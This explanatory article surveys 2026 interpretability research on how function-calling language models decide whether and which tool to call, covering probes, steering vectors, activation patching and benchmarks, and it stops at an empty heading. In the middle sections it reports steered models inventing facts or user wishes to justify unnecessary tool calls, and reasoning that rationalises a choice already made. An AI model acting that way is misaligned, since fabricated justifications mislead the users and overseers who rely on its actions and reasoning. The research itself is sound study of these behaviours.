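# How function-calling language models internally decide whether and which tool to call

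## What a tool call is and how its internal causes are studied

Function calling, also known as tool calling or tool use, lets a large language model use outside software. The model itself only produces text. A developer describes functions to it, such as a weather service or a database query, and the model can then write a structured request for one of them instead of an ordinary answer. The developer's program reads the request, runs the function and returns the result. Chat assistants search the web this way, and software agents use it to send messages, schedule meetings and issue refunds. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, point out that a wrong call of this sort can do harm that a retry cannot undo.

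Before a model writes the first word of a tool call, it has already processed the whole prompt, and the numbers it computed along the way, called activations, carry information about what it will write next. Several research groups, nearly all publishing in 2026, have tried to predict from these activations whether the model will call a tool and which one, and to change the outcome by editing them. This requires access to the activations, so the research relies on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Most of the models studied have between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

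### One request from prompt to answer

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides an exchange into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call. The application runs the code, then sends the result back in a second request. Finally, the model writes an answer or another call. "What is the weather in Tokyo?", a request from Wu and colleagues' experiments, can illustrate these steps.

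The developer first defines the tool. A definition has a name, say `get_weather`, a short description of what the function does, and a schema for its arguments, here a location and perhaps a unit of temperature. These definitions reach the network as text in the prompt. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions at the head of the prompt, where they take up context like any other text. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a documentation page for Alibaba's Qwen models, shows the full layout: a line stating that the model may call functions, then the schemas, then a template for a call, which is a JSON object with a name and arguments between two markers. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls this fixed part of the prompt the scaffold. It can be several hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while the question about Tokyo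 takes fewer than ten.

The user's question and a marker that opens the model's turn follow the scaffold. The final token of the template is the last prompt token. Most of the studies measure at this position because the model has processed everything that can affect its first output token but has not yet written anything.

The model then generates its response one token at a time. In Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off, the first generated token is either a special token that opens a tool call or the beginning of a text answer. Mistral and Granite models have their own tool-call tokens. Gong and colleagues can therefore define the decision to call a tool by whether the tool-call token scores highest among the candidates for the first position. "Decision" in this sense does not imply that the model deliberates.

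The definition does not fit every setup. According to Qwen's documentation, a message can contain both ordinary text and a call, so a reply that opens with a word can still contain a call later. For reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they act, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, record hidden activations before, during and after the thinking, and label each case by whether a call followed. Wu and colleagues, who study the choice among tools, bypass the call decision in their synthetic experiments by using a prompt that already contains the opening of a JSON call, so the model only has to continue with a name.

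If the model calls a tool, it next generates the tool's name, often as several tokens, and then the arguments, with "Tokyo" as the location. The application runs the function and adds the result, such as a temperature of 25 degrees Celsius, to the conversation (Qwen's template treats it as a special kind of user message). The model then processes the longer prompt, which has a new last token, and decides again whether to report the temperature or call another tool. A long agent task repeats this loop many times.

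### Need, call, choice and arguments

Four things can vary independently in such an exchange, and studies with similar titles often measure different ones.

Tool necessity is whether a particular model needs a tool to get a particular task right. Researchers measure it by letting the model try the task without tools. No model can work out the current weather in Tokyo from its parameters, but one model may multiply two four-digit numbers correctly without a tool where another fails. A dataset that labels every multiplication as needing a calculator will then be wrong about the first model, even if that model is behaving correctly.

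The call decision is whether the model calls any tool or answers in text. The model can fail to call a tool it needs or call one unnecessarily. A model that replies "sunny, 22 degrees" to a weather question without calling a tool has made the weather up. A model has probably over-called if it runs a web search for the capital of Japan or calls a tool when none on the list fits. Esakkiraja and colleagues deliberately produced the last kind of error. They asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was `set_volume`. The model correctly replied that it could not play music, but after the researchers pushed its activations toward calling, it set the volume to 100.

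Tool choice is which of the listed tools the model calls. A model can correctly decide to call a tool but choose `get_news` instead of `get_weather`. Even with the right tool, the arguments can be wrong. The call might contain Kyoto instead of Tokyo, or a user might ask about "the weather" without naming a city and the model might fill one in instead of asking. The arguments also depend on the tool name, which comes before them. When Wu and colleagues switched the Tokyo call from a weather tool to a search tool by changing the model's activations, the argument changed from "Tokyo" to "weather in Tokyo". A switch from translation to music produced a request for a song called "hello", which fits the music tool's format but makes no sense. Supplying the new name directly, without changing the activations, had a similar effect on the arguments, so the adaptation may come from the name alone.

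Behavioural tests confirm that one model can be better than another at writing correct calls but worse at withholding calls when no tool is suitable. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) report in *When2Call* that Llama 3.1 70B wrote a correct call in 68.3% of cases where a suitable tool was available, compared with 37.6% for Llama 3.2 3B. When the available tools were irrelevant, the 3B model correctly held back in 46.6% of cases, compared with 36.5% for the 70B model.

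Their benchmark, When2Call, tests whether a model picks the right kind of reply: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that it cannot answer, or a direct answer. A direct answer is always wrong because every question requires a tool. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) mainly checks whether the model writes correct calls, and also tests abstention and multi-step work. *τ-bench* by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025) simulates customer service conversations with a retailer or an airline and scores the agent by the state of the database at the end. *τ²-Bench* by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) mainly adds a telecom domain, in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode.

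Results on these benchmarks can be hard to compare. Esakkiraja and colleagues say the model should answer about 12% of When2Call's items directly, but Ross and colleagues' own count includes no such items: of 3,652 test questions, 1,295 require a call, 1,062 a follow-up question and 1,295 an admission that the model can't answer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, a later release, includes fixes to the existing customer-service domains, so scores from different versions may not match.

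### Inside the network

A language model of this kind is a transformer, a stack of layers. Qwen3-8B, the model that Gong and colleagues examine most closely, has 36. The network first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in this model, and each layer then adds something to the vector at every position. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, so that a head working at the end of the prompt can pick up the word "weather" from the request, or the call format from the scaffold. MLP blocks, also known as feed-forward layers, take the vector at a single position and compute a further contribution from it alone. Leaving out some rescaling steps, one layer does this:

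h (after) = h (before) + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The running total h is the hidden state, or residual stream. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last prompt token is the only position that can combine information from the whole prompt before the model starts writing.

After the final layer, the network turns the hidden state h at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 150,000 of them for Qwen. Each token has its own vector of output weights, u, and its score, or logit, is the dot product u · h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Another function then turns the logits into probabilities. Gong and colleagues compared coding requests that trigger a tool call with near-copies that do not, and found that the tool-call token's logit averaged 32.3 on the requests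 that trigger a call and 25.1 on the near-copies. Either number is hard to interpret without the other tokens' logits, because the model writes the tool-call token only if no other token scores higher (or, when the software samples at random, with the corresponding probability).

### Probes and steering directions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states while the model stays fixed. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

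p = σ(w · h + b)

where w and b are learned numbers and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Esakkiraja and colleagues predict a call when p is at least 0.5, and train a separate probe for each combination of layer and position they test. That shows where in the network the information is available. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead joins the states from all layers into one long input, which can help accuracy but cannot say which layer mattered.

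A probe's labels determine what it is trained to predict. The probe in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* predicts whether a tool is needed, while the probe from Esakkiraja and colleagues predicts the call the model goes on to make. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains both kinds of probe on the same hidden states. Even with the right labels, a probe may detect something that merely correlates with them. If most of the requests that lead to calls are about weather and most of the others are about poetry, a probe can do very well by detecting the topic, and its accuracy would then reveal little about how the model arrives at a call.

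Steering changes the hidden state instead of only measuring it. The common recipe takes the average state over examples where the model calls a tool, subtracts the average over examples where it does not, and adds a multiple of the difference v during a new run:

v = mean(call) − mean(no call)

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model toward calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The same arithmetic works for tool choice if the two averages come from requests for two different tools. Values of α can't be compared across studies because the length of v differs. Wu and colleagues use 0.7 or 1, while Esakkiraja and colleagues use values between 4 and 30. Wu and colleagues also add their vector only once, at the last prompt token, whereas Esakkiraja and colleagues keep applying theirs as the model writes.

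Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, that states before a call averaged (3, 1), and that states before a text answer averaged (1, 2). The difference is v = (2, −1), and the midpoint between the averages is (2, 1.5). A simple readout scores a new state by its position along v relative to the midpoint:

score = v · (h − midpoint)

A positive score predicts a call, and a negative score predicts text. A new request produces the state (1.5, 1.8). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (−0.5, 0.3), and the score is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.3 = −1.3, so the readout predicts text. Adding half of v, which is (1, −0.5), changes the state to (2.5, 1.3). Its offset from the midpoint is now (0.5, −0.2), and the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.2) = +1.2, so the readout predicts a call.

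This last step is just arithmetic. Adding αv always raises the score by α times the squared length of v, here 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, whatever the rest of the network does. To learn anything from a steering experiment, researchers must let the later layers run and look at what the model writes. They also need a comparison, usually a random vector of the same length, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb the output. In the toy case, a push along (1, 2) would leave the score unchanged because that direction is at right angles to v. If such a push changed the reply just as often, the effect would not depend on the direction from text to call.

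### Patching, attribution and sparse features

Activation patching uses pairs of individual prompts instead of averages. Researchers run the model on two prompts, one that leads to a call and one that does not, copy an activation from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the reply changes to a call, the copied activation carried information that affects whether the model calls a tool. Repeating this at every layer and at several positions maps where the model represents the difference between the two prompts. The map is more informative when the prompts are similar. Gong and colleagues change only one verb, turning a request to write some code into a request to discuss it.

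How much one copies affects what patching can show. In the toy example, patching would replace (1.5, 1.8) with another run's entire state, say (2.8, 0.7), including anything unrelated to calling. At the top of the network, a full copy at the last position always succeeds because the output depends on nothing else, so the interesting result is the earliest layer at which the copy works. Wu and colleagues also copy the output of one head or one MLP block at a time, a narrower test that can point to individual components.

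Direct logit attribution measures how much each component directly adds to a token's score. The final hidden state is a sum of contributions from the components, so if the final rescaling is held constant, its dot product with the token's output weights is also a sum, with one term per component. If the tool-call token's output weights were (1, −1) and a head wrote (0.3, −0.2) into the state, that head's direct contribution would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The method misses indirect effects. For example, an early MLP block can be essential to a call but contribute almost nothing directly, because it affects the score by changing the inputs to later components.

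Heads and MLP blocks are large units that take part in many computations, so some studies split their activity further. A sparse autoencoder is a second, separately trained network that rebuilds a hidden state from a long list of possible parts, of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder does the same for what an MLP block computes, and a crosscoder covers several layers or models together. Gong and colleagues write the transcoder's approximation as

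MLP(x) ≈ b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

where each feature has a fixed direction w and an activation a that is zero or positive. Their transcoders have 655,360 features across four layers. Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, so a label such as "tool not needed" is an interpretation. A feature's activation is a readout like any other until someone changes it and observes the result.

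None of these methods directly shows how a model normally comes to call a tool. A probe can detect information that later layers never use, and an intervention can change the model's behavior by a route that the unedited model does not take. For example, a steering vector that happens to point along the tool-call token's output weights would raise that token's score directly, bypassing whatever normally raises it. The evidence that a model normally uses a particular direction is stronger when the direction was read from ordinary runs, adding it produces calls, subtracting it prevents them, random vectors do neither, and the effect appears well before the final layer.

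In 2023 Timo Schick and colleagues showed with Toolformer that a language model can learn when and how to call tools. The same year Alexander Turner and colleagues published a method for steering models by adding vectors to their activations, and in 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. Refusal resembles the call decision because in both cases the model can give two quite different kinds of reply from the same position. The tool-calling studies adopted the steering technique with few changes, and Wu and colleagues present their method as extending it to a choice among many tools.

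### How the studies keep score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a readout gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three requests that led to calls scored 2.0, 0.4 and −0.5, and two that led to text scored 0.1 and −1.0. The call scores higher in five of the six possible call-text pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing readouts because it needs no cut-off between "call" and "text", but a readout with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a given cut-off.

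The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) applies after that choice. It combines the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

An MCC of 1 means every prediction is right, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means every prediction is wrong. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a probe used the features of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS to predict whether a step required a tool. It correctly classified 760 steps that required a tool and 741 that did not, but missed 267 that required one and raised 225 false alarms. Its accuracy was 75% and its MCC about 0.51. So an MCC of 0.5 indicates a moderately good probe, unlike an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

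One measure of an intervention's effect is the flip rate, the share of replies that change from text to a call or from a call to text. Gong and colleagues also report how much of the original gap in the tool-call logit an intervention closes. With average logits of 32.3 and 25.1, the gap is 7.2, so an intervention that raised the lower average by 3.6 would score 0.5. The two measures can disagree, because closing half the gap may flip nearly every reply or none, depending on how close the competing tokens' logits were to begin with.

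## Reading a coming call before the model writes anything

The simplest readout of a coming call is the model's own output. In models with a tool-call token, the probability of that token at the first output position measures how strongly the model leans toward calling a tool. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, use its logarithm as a score for a request q:

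s(q) = log p(tool-call token | prompt containing q)

A probability of one half gives a score of about −0.7, and one in a thousand gives about −6.9. Computing the score takes one forward pass over the prompt and needs no training or labels. Calls to all the tools on the list start with the same token, so the score measures how likely the model is to call a tool, but not which one it would choose. Chen and colleagues found that the score ranks new requests well by how readily the model actually calls a tool.

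The score misses calls that begin in the middle of an answer, so Chen and colleagues let the model write its whole reply whenever they need an actual call rate. GPT-OSS has no single opening token, so for that model they adapt the score to compare its leaning toward the tool-call route with its leaning toward a direct answer. For models that reason first, they had to skip the reasoning, because the first token of such a reply opens the reasoning whether or not a call comes later.

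Any probe at the last prompt token has to be compared with this score. Because each logit is a dot product u · h (leaving out the last rescaling step), the log-odds of the tool-call token against the likeliest first word of a text answer are

log p(call token) − log p(text token) = (u_call − u_text) · h

This has the same form as a logistic probe, w · h + b. A probe trained on the last layer can succeed by finding weights close to u_call − u_text, in which case it only repeats what the output is about to show.

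A probe's success is more informative in earlier layers, where the hidden state is not yet in the form the output weights need, or at earlier positions in the prompt. The action probes in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* reached a Matthews correlation coefficient of at least 0.4 at most layers and token positions in nearly every model tested, and did best in late layers near the end of the prompt. The hardest test is a model that writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning between the probed position and the call. Its next token begins the reasoning whether or not it later calls a tool, so a successful probe must be using information that the next token does not reveal.

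### Readings before and during the reasoning

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested this case with two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used When2Call and a second test set built from two parts of BFCL, one where no available tool matches the request and one with simple requests that a listed tool can handle. They probed roughly every fourth layer at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning.

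Before the model had written any reasoning, the best probes reached an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three of them. Probes on the middle to late layers did best. As the model reasoned, accuracy dropped to a low about 5% of the way through, then climbed back to nearly 100% by the end. The probe's yes-or-no prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases. Probes on GPT-OSS-20B, tested at medium and high reasoning effort, showed the same strong start, dip and recovery, but their early predictions matched their final ones less often.

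Two unrelated readings would agree about half the time if calls and text answers were equally common, so 80% agreement is substantial. The prediction still changed in up to a fifth of cases while the model reasoned. The probe may have been wrong at the start in some of these cases, and the model's leaning may have shifted in others, but the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip appears because reasoning introduces uncertainty. It might also come from the measurement. Before the reasoning starts, every example ends on the same piece of template, so a probe can learn what the hidden state at that fixed token looks like before a call. But 5% into the reasoning, the token varies between examples, and might be "user" in one and "the" in another. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with multiple-choice questions in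 *Reasoning Theater*. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance across the reasoning, while probes that pooled the hidden states of all the tokens so far, with learned weights, could predict the coming answer. So the information may still be present during the dip, but in the hidden states of earlier tokens, which a single-token probe does not use.

The near-perfect reading at the end also needs care, because the probe may only be picking up what the model has already written. By then the model has usually stated its conclusion ("So I'll call the function with…"), and the hidden state can carry the content of that sentence.

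### What happens when researchers push the reasoning model

To test whether the early signal affects the action, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed a steering direction from the hidden states just before the reasoning and added multiples of it at one layer. For each model and benchmark, they tried to induce a call in 100 held-out cases where the model had not called a tool, and to suppress the call in another 100 held-out cases where it had.

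| Model and benchmark | Steering strengths | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 26%, 49% | 16%, 38%, 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4, 8, 12 | 6%, 12%, 26% | 11%, 32%, 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4, 8, 12 | 10%, 9%, 11% | 3%, 13%, 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10, 20, 30 | 9%, 27%, 58% | 29%, 52%, 79% |

The last row uses larger strengths because GLM's activations were much larger in that setting. Stronger steering flipped more decisions everywhere except in GLM's suppression runs on When2Call, where the rate stayed near 10%. As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated task, judging statements true or false. It flipped no decisions, so general disruption of the model can't explain the effect.

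Steering also often lengthened the reasoning. When it induced a call in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the average reasoning grew from 420 to 735 tokens. When it failed to induce one, the length hardly changed (158 tokens before, 156 after). With suppression, by contrast, Qwen3-4B's reasoning more than doubled, from 208 to 477 tokens, in the When2Call cases where steering failed and the model still made the call.

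Esakkiraja and colleagues do not discuss another pattern in these figures. In seven of the eight comparisons, the *unsteered* model reasoned for much longer in the cases that steering flipped than in the cases it did not. In the eighth, the lengths were about equal. If a model reasons longer about requests it finds harder to decide, then steering mainly changed decisions that were already close.

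The researchers then asked two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare each steered reply with the original and sort the change into one of six categories. A steered reply could argue smoothly for the opposite action, invent facts or user wishes to support its action, or admit an obstacle and then dismiss it. It could also hedge at much greater length, waver between the two actions, or show no meaningful difference. The two judges chose the same category in 62% to 93% of cases, depending on the setting. If both had picked at random, they would have agreed in about 1 in 6 cases, far less often than they did. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the chance level as 1 in 36, but that is the chance of both judges picking one particular category.

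The judges agreed on a category for 161 induced calls across both models and benchmarks, and nearly all of these fell into two. In 108, the model had invented support for the call, and in 48 it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. The "Baby Shark" call is in the second category. The probe had put the chance of a call at only 0.16. Under steering, the model still wrote in its reasoning that the tool only adjusts the volume and that the user wanted music, but then concluded that setting the volume was the correct action.

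By contrast, when steered away from a call, the model rarely invented details but hesitated a lot. Asked for a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally called the search tool after a few sentences, and the probe put the probability of a call at 0.9992. Under steering, it reasoned almost three times as long, raised the concern that the tool's description used "New York, NY" as its example of a city, and told the user that it needed the state. Asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, the steered model reasoned more than three times as long and questioned whether the tool accepted states, but still made the same call.

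Esakkiraja and colleagues read the induced calls as rationalisation, meaning that the action is in effect already fixed and the model's reasoning justifies it afterwards. But part of the pattern follows from the set-up. The experiment induced calls in cases where the model had originally made none, often because no tool fitted the request or the user had left something out. No good argument supports using a volume control to play a song, for example, so any reasoning that ends in that call must ignore the mismatch or make something up. The experiment shows that the written reasoning often failed to stop a bad call, but it is harder to tell whether the reasoning played any part in producing the call.

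### Does the model decide before it reasons?

*Therefore I am. I Think* concludes that reasoning models "can encode action choices before they begin to deliberate in text". This is weaker than what the title suggests, which is that the decision comes first and the thinking second. Even the weaker claim holds only if the early signal represents the action, and it might only represent the request.

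In half of the BFCL test set, a listed tool matches the request, and in the other half none does. A sensible model will mostly call a tool in the first half and answer in text in the second. A probe that detects only whether a tool fits, or a difference in style between the halves, will therefore predict the action well even if the model has not yet decided what to do. One check is to train a classifier on the words of the prompt alone and see how much the hidden states add, but Esakkiraja and colleagues report no such comparison.

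*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) makes that comparison for a related decision, in which an assistant following a conversation among several people must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model was Qwen3-8B with reasoning mode on. Before the reasoning, a probe on the hidden states predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.664, while a classifier that saw only word frequencies in the text reached 0.631, a difference within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. It was still no better than the text classifier at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning, so the choice became readable only near the end.

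They also found that the choice of test items can create an early signal. When they mixed moments that call for an interruption with ordinary stretches of dialogue, the early probe did better, apparently because it could tell the two kinds of conversation apart. The advantage nearly disappeared when they compared only similar conversations. The BFCL set has the same weakness, since its two halves come from different parts of the benchmark.

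*Why2Speak* does not refute the tool-calling result. Deciding whether to speak in a meeting differs from deciding whether to call a tool, and Qwen3-8B did the meeting task badly. With reasoning switched off, it chose to speak at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so it may have had no useful early leaning for a probe to find. Most of the probing used three-line excerpts. On complete conversations, the hidden states did hold a modest early signal beyond what the text provided. The readings partway through the reasoning came from single tokens, so they may have missed information stored elsewhere. Still, the study shows that a reasoning model can begin without a readable decision and end with one, and that a text-only comparison can change the interpretation of an early probe.

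*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from tool calls themselves. Its test of over-calling uses only requests for which no available tool is suitable, so a probe can't predict which requests will trigger a call just by detecting that a tool fits. With reasoning switched off, the detector predicted these unnecessary calls at the last prompt token with an AUROC between 0.91 and 1.00 across six models. Some prompts listed no tools and others listed an unsuitable one, which may have helped the detector. The reply also starts immediately after that token when reasoning is off, so the detector may partly be picking up the output the model is about to write. With reasoning switched on, the most informative position was the end of the reasoning instead of the end of the prompt. The models also made fewer unnecessary calls and missed more necessary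 ones, which would be hard to explain if the outcome were always fixed before the reasoning began.

The steering experiment does not settle the order of events either. Esakkiraja and colleagues computed their vector from the state before the reasoning, but they added it while the model read the prompt and again at every step as it wrote. The vector could therefore have affected the reading of the prompt, the reasoning, or the point where the model either opened a call or did not. One comparison suggests that the later steps matter. At the highest strength on When2Call, steering suppressed 49% of Qwen3-4B's calls with reasoning on but only 18% with it off, and the rates for inducing calls were 62% and 29%. If steering worked mainly by changing a decision already in place at the end of the prompt, we would not expect reasoning to make so much difference. Reasoning makes the reply longer, so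 the vector is added at more steps and the model has more text to build on.

There is also some doubt about what the vector represents. Because it is a difference between averages, it may contain "a suitable tool is available" or "the user has given all the details" along with any leaning toward a call. The Pleasanton example fits this reading well. When pushed away from calling, the model began to treat a complete request as incomplete, then responded as an assistant reasonably would to an incomplete request. On this reading, the vector changed how the model interpreted the request, and the model's reasoning from that false premise determined its response. This failure differs from inventing reasons for an action already chosen, although both can produce the same text.

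Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, ran into both problems in a study of yes-or-no questions. They used instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, which write out steps when asked but have no special training to reason. Before the written steps began, a probe could predict the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally large pushes at right angles to it. In some steered replies, the model invented premises, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it stated correct premises and drew the opposite conclusion, which suggests that steering can change the answer without acting through the written argument. Like Esakkiraja and colleagues, they kept adding the vector up to and including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have biased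 the answer tokens directly. They propose stopping the steering before the model states its answer. Neither study ran the complementary test of steering only at the end of the prompt.

Cox and colleagues repeated the work on GPT-OSS-20B, which is trained to reason. The probes were weaker on most tasks, and steering had almost no effect beyond that of the comparison pushes. Steering was this weak even on questions about anachronisms, where the early probe still scored above 0.9. So an accurate early probe does not guarantee that the reasoning model depends on what the probe reads. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering test because its architecture would have needed a different technique.

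### When reasoning changes the outcome

Another approach is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it act at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this before the first sentence of reasoning and after every sentence. When asked to select one tool from a list, Qwen3-4B named the same tool at every point in 97.7% of cases. The other Qwen3 models were similarly stable, and GPT-OSS-20B named the same tool throughout in 87% of cases at high reasoning effort and 93% at medium. On math problems with numerical answers, Qwen3-4B gave the same answer throughout in only 19.4% of cases.

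This result doesn't rely on a probe, so it avoids the question of what a probe detects. But it covers only which tool the model chooses, not whether it calls one, because the test never let the model answer in text. The arguments were also less settled than the choice of tool. When Datta and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write search queries, the query kept essentially the same meaning from start to finish in 53.5% of cases. So a model can settle on the search tool early and still use its reasoning to work out what to search for.

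Reasoning that points to a different answer can change a model's answer, even when cutting the reasoning short does not. Cox and colleagues replaced the written steps with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed. When they instead inserted steps containing a mistake, between 52% and 78% of the answers to the anachronism questions changed, even though the models hardly needed the reasoning to answer those questions.

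How much the reasoning contributes seems to depend mostly on the difficulty of the task. Boppana and colleagues tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. At each stage of the reasoning, they compared a probe's prediction of the final answer with the prediction of another language model that read the text written so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both predictions began near chance and improved together. They measured the mismatch as the difference between the rates at which the two predictions improved. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two sets was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B,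 with a mismatch of 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Model size also mattered. On the recall questions, the probe started near chance for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and improved mostly in the second half of the model's reasoning. Even in DeepSeek-R1, visible changes of course, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, were about twice as frequent per step in replies where the probe was less than fully confident. Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that such moments usually reflect real uncertainty, though they did not find that either the probe's reading or the text consistently changed first.

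Many requests in When2Call and BFCL are probably closer to the easy questions. When a user asks for the weather and the list contains a weather tool, the choice is simple enough that even a 4-billion-parameter model can lean strongly toward one action before it reasons. Reasoning can matter more when a tool only partly fits the request or a detail may be missing. An average over the benchmark hides these cases. A fairer test of whether the model decides before reasoning would report the early readings separately for requests where the model's action varies between runs.

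## Knowing that a tool is needed and deciding to call one

A readout can correctly predict that a model will call a tool even when the model doesn't need it. Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Yize Cheng and colleagues gave four models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems without a calculator. By their standard, Qwen3-8B needed one for 14% of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 52%. The correct label for whether a calculator is needed therefore differs between these two models on more than a third of the problems.

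### Three ways to label need

In early work, people or other language models judged which requests call for a tool. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, used such labels to test MeCo, a method that asks the model whether it needs a tool and then checks the answer by applying a probe to a hidden state. To build the probe, they took requests with yes-or-no answers written by a commercial model and ran them under two contrasting instructions, one of which asked the model to assess itself. The probe is the main direction in which the paired hidden states differed.

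MeCo scores the model's hidden state at the first token of its answer, "Yes" or "No", at one layer near the end of the network. Correct Yes answers tend to score higher than mistaken Yes answers, while correct No answers tend to score lower than mistaken No answers, so MeCo uses a separate threshold for each answer. On Metatool, a benchmark of 1,040 requests, Llama-3-8B's unadjusted answers matched the labels 58.3% of the time. A tuned threshold on the probability of "Yes" raised this to 62.7%, and MeCo raised it to 74.0%. When the prompt also gave reasons and examples, the three figures were much closer, at 61.9%, 63.5% and 65.0%. On a separate test of whether to look information up, the probability of "Yes" did almost as well as MeCo (75% against 76%), so the hidden state added little to the output probability there.

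Human reviewers checked the requests in MeCa, a larger benchmark that Li and colleagues built, but each request still has the same label for every model. The two 2026 studies at the center of this section measure need by having the model try each task without tools. Chung-En Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, give the model one attempt and label the task tool-necessary if that attempt fails. Cheng and colleagues give it ten attempts, sampled with some randomness, and label the tool unnecessary only if all ten are right.

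These two standards can give different labels for the same problem. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 90% chance of passing a single attempt but only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of passing ten in a row, which makes the ten-attempt standard strict. The single-attempt label is noisy because it depends on one sample. Cheng and colleagues varied the number of attempts and found that the share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a calculator, averaged over the four models, rose from 26.2% with five attempts to 34.7% with fifteen. Whether a model needs a tool therefore depends on how reliable it is required to be. Both labels also assume that the tool would succeed where the model fails.

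### Tasks with a controlled need for tools

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, When2Tool, from 18 simulated environments that cover three reasons a model may need a tool. Six environments test computations of different sizes, from 20 + 20 to products of numbers with ten or more digits. Six test knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about invented entities. The last six test whether the model can follow a procedure without mistakes, from printing the length of a word to tracing a loop through 111 steps. In each group, five environments take a single step and one chains three steps.

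Every environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models solved on average 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, solved 37% of the easy tasks, so some models may need a tool even for easy tasks.

When the prompt offered tools but gave no advice on when to use them, the models called them freely. On the 750 easy single-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482. Sun and colleagues then told the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly. The three smaller Qwen models dropped useful calls along with useless ones, and their accuracy fell by 16 to 19 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, cutting one call per task lowered accuracy by 17 points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

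Sun and colleagues' conclusion that prompts cut calls indiscriminately describes only half of their models well. Qwen3-32B and the two Llama models made 20% to 23% fewer calls under the same instruction, and their accuracy changed by −0.8, +2.0 and +1.1 points.

Asking the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting also gave mixed results. The Llama models often wrote that they would call a tool but then failed to produce a valid call, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Because this was a formatting failure, it is little evidence of whether the model can judge when it needs a tool. Qwen3-4B made about half as many calls, and its accuracy fell less, from 89.2% to 83.4%.

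### Probe&Prefill

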